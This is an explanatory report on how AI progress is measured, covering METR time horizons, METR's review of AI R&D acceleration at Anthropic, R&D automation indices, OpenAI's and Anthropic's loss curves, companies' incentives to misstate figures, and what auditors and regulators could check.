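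Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives figures of about four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was released in February 2026, two months after GPT-5.2, and its figure is twice as high.

METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 ranges from 5 to 66 hours. The low end is slightly below GPT-5.2's central estimate of about six hours, and the high end is 11 times that estimate. The range is wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, which left METR with too few failures to determine the model's limit. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artifact.

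A model's measured time horizon also depends on the chosen success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 percent success rate but only 27 minutes at 80 percent, about the same as for older models. The 50 percent figure is more useful to a government worried about the most a model might do, and the 80 percent figure to one that wants to know how much work companies could safely hand over.

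By spring, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, a figure Anthropic repeats in a copy of its June post on AI development. METR's tests could no longer measure the best models well, so it needed evidence from inside a company to tell whether progress was speeding up.

### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October. It reviewed training compute, staffing, surveys and test results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The analysis was independent, but most of the data came from Anthropic.

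METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8.

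Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a lower speedup of 1.7, and METR attributed the difference to the unreleased models METR had included, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, points out that with public models alone, someone could argue that there had been one jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace.

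METR's figure depends heavily on the method too. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analyzed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. METR also warned that progress before October 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later acceleration. "About double" is therefore a reasonable estimate for Anthropic, but a weak basis for claims about the whole industry.

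METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speedup to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If that is right, an official who received an exact operation count for every Anthropic model through mandatory reporting might have seen steady growth in compute while the models were improving twice as fast.

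Employees gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR called this very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual productivity differs from a company's rate of progress. Both figures can be roughly right. For example, if AI makes 60 percent of a researcher's work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes only 2.2 times as fast.

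METR had criticized Anthropic's use of staff opinions before. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a February risk report from the company did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also criticized the report's survey of only 16 employees. Even if nobody in a random sample of 16 believed that AI could replace a junior researcher, up to about 17 percent of all staff might believe it.

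### How much research does AI lead?

Anthropic publishes another measure, its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its research work Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Raj, the share of work at that level rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

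The rise is so large partly because the measure counts only tasks that reach a fixed level. If one of a company's 100 tasks is at AL4 in February and 25 others move up from AL3 by August, the share that AI leads grows 26-fold, but the average task moves up only a quarter of a level. Publishing the share at every level each month would show whether tasks were moving steadily up the scale or clustering just below AL4.

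According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index, which it calls a prototype, from records such as Slack messages and internal documents. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it also used its own models to rate the work. A newer model might rate the same task differently, so the company would have to rate old records again with each new version to keep the series consistent.

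No outsider appears to have recalculated the 26 percent figure. METR's review supports the general picture, since the researchers heard that AI mostly assisted people and expected fully autonomous work to play a larger role soon. But METR measured how fast models improved, and a company could let AI lead many more tasks, such as routine ones, without improving its models any faster.

OpenAI made a similar claim in September in a post called *Research acceleration*, reporting that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's definition allows such help, but METR's time horizon counts only what a model finishes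 without it. OpenAI's claim is also hard to compare with Anthropic's, because Anthropic reports a share of its work and OpenAI reports passing a milestone.

### Prediction scores from OpenAI and Anthropic

In November OpenAI published a data series that outsiders could not have produced. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, tracks how well each model predicts the next token of text after pre-training, measured by log-perplexity, also called loss, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that produced new mathematical results about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely options, and the recent model among 2.1.

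A measure of how well models predict text could be used for many years because, unlike the tests that OpenAI has had to retire, the task never becomes trivial. Prediction error has a lower limit, since text is partly unpredictable, but OpenAI doesn't know what that limit is.

The series also leaves out a large part of recent progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Over the same period, METR's time horizon rose from about four minutes to about six hours. Most of the improvement came from training after the pre-training stage, which loss does not measure.

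Outsiders can't easily check the figures because OpenAI measured loss on its own internal code. thezvi reports that the held-out sample was small. He also says the series may not correct for a change in tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. If a new tokenizer makes larger pieces, the loss per token changes even if the model predicts the text equally well. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI trends, suspected that the shape of the curve was an artifact of measurement, though thezvi doubts it.

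In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the company's own loss curve in December and noted that labs rarely share such data. Readers now have two curves but can't use them to rank the models, because each company uses its own test text. A regulator could solve that by having every developer run its models on the same secret collection of text and adjusting for tokenizers in a common way.

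Explanations for the two companies' acceleration also differ. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in its loss in 2026 mainly to long-term research and compute investments, and to a lesser extent to automation, while METR attributes most of Anthropic's speedup to AI. Both explanations may be right, since the measures and the companies differ, but OpenAI's has had no comparable outside review.

### Reasons to overstate or understate

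Companies have commercial reasons to make progress look fast. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic was preparing to go public when METR published its findings. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to outdo each other's time horizons. A claim that AI leads a quarter of a company's research is attractive to investors as well as a warning to regulators.

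Developers have equally good reasons to make progress look slow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had, by July 15, crossed an early warning threshold in the company's safety policy. METR also said that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates" the acceleration. This shows that a company's figures can be wrong in the direction that spares it extra duties. It doesn't prove that Anthropic lowered its figures on purpose, as METR's researchers remained very uncertain about the evidence.

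Legal thresholds create the same pressure. If Fernhill's engineers record utilization roughly, the company can assume 30 percent, report 9 × 10^25 operations and stay outside the laws of California, New York and Illinois. If it assumed 40 percent, those laws would apply. Pachocki proposes a shared limit on loss, but this would reward developers for choosing test text on which their models do badly, or for shifting effort to reinforcement learning, which can improve a model without lowering its loss.

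Competition can make companies withhold figures altogether. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, admitted in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions on commercial grounds and said that faster rivals would increase the risks.

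Independent researchers can have conflicts of interest too. METR depends on donations and takes no payment from the companies whose models it tests, but those companies give it free model access and computing credits. A company that disliked its conclusions could withdraw that help.

Some outside evidence doesn't require developers' cooperation, but it can mislead in other ways. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, used company revenue, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This apparent acceleration did not require either OpenAI or Anthropic to grow faster. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

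### What auditors could fix

An auditor with access to company records could settle some of these disputes and not others.

| Developer's figure | What an auditor could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Machine logs, number format, and which stages of training the company included | How much the compute improved the model |
| List of models | Training records for models the company never released | Which unfinished experiments count as models |
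| Share of research led by AI | A random sample of tasks, rated by people who don't know the AI's rating | Whether the tasks matter for progress |
| Staff estimates of productivity | Who received the survey and how the company worded it | Whether people can judge their own speedup |
| Rate of improvement | The same calculation with other starting dates and tests | What caused the change |

Compute is the simplest figure to check. Developers' logs would replace the guess about utilization, and changing that guess alone could move Fernhill's estimate from 9 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

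In its review, METR saw private evidence but could not share much of it, so readers have to trust its judgment. It was allowed to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know how much they cannot check. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that rivals would learn from the redacted material, but that does not justify withholding it from an authority bound by confidentiality rules. BIS, under the Defense Production Act, or the European AI Office could receive the unredacted data and appoint its own reviewers to check METR's conclusions.

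### Have mandatory filings produced a forecast?

It is unclear whether any government or independent forecaster has published a forecast based on mandatory filings. Kumar and Manning's forecast and Epoch AI's both relied on public data. In its 2024 proposal, BIS cited Epoch AI instead of its own survey, and Epoch AI says the UK government also cites its research. The European AI Office has not said whether its briefings on trends used developers' filings.

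BIS may be able to publish a trend without revealing individual companies' figures. If only two companies reported, each could subtract its own figure from a published total to get the other's. If BIS published only the combined growth rate, say fivefold, neither could work out the other's figures without already knowing the figure for one of the years. If that figure leaked, however, the other company could calculate the rest from the published growth rates.
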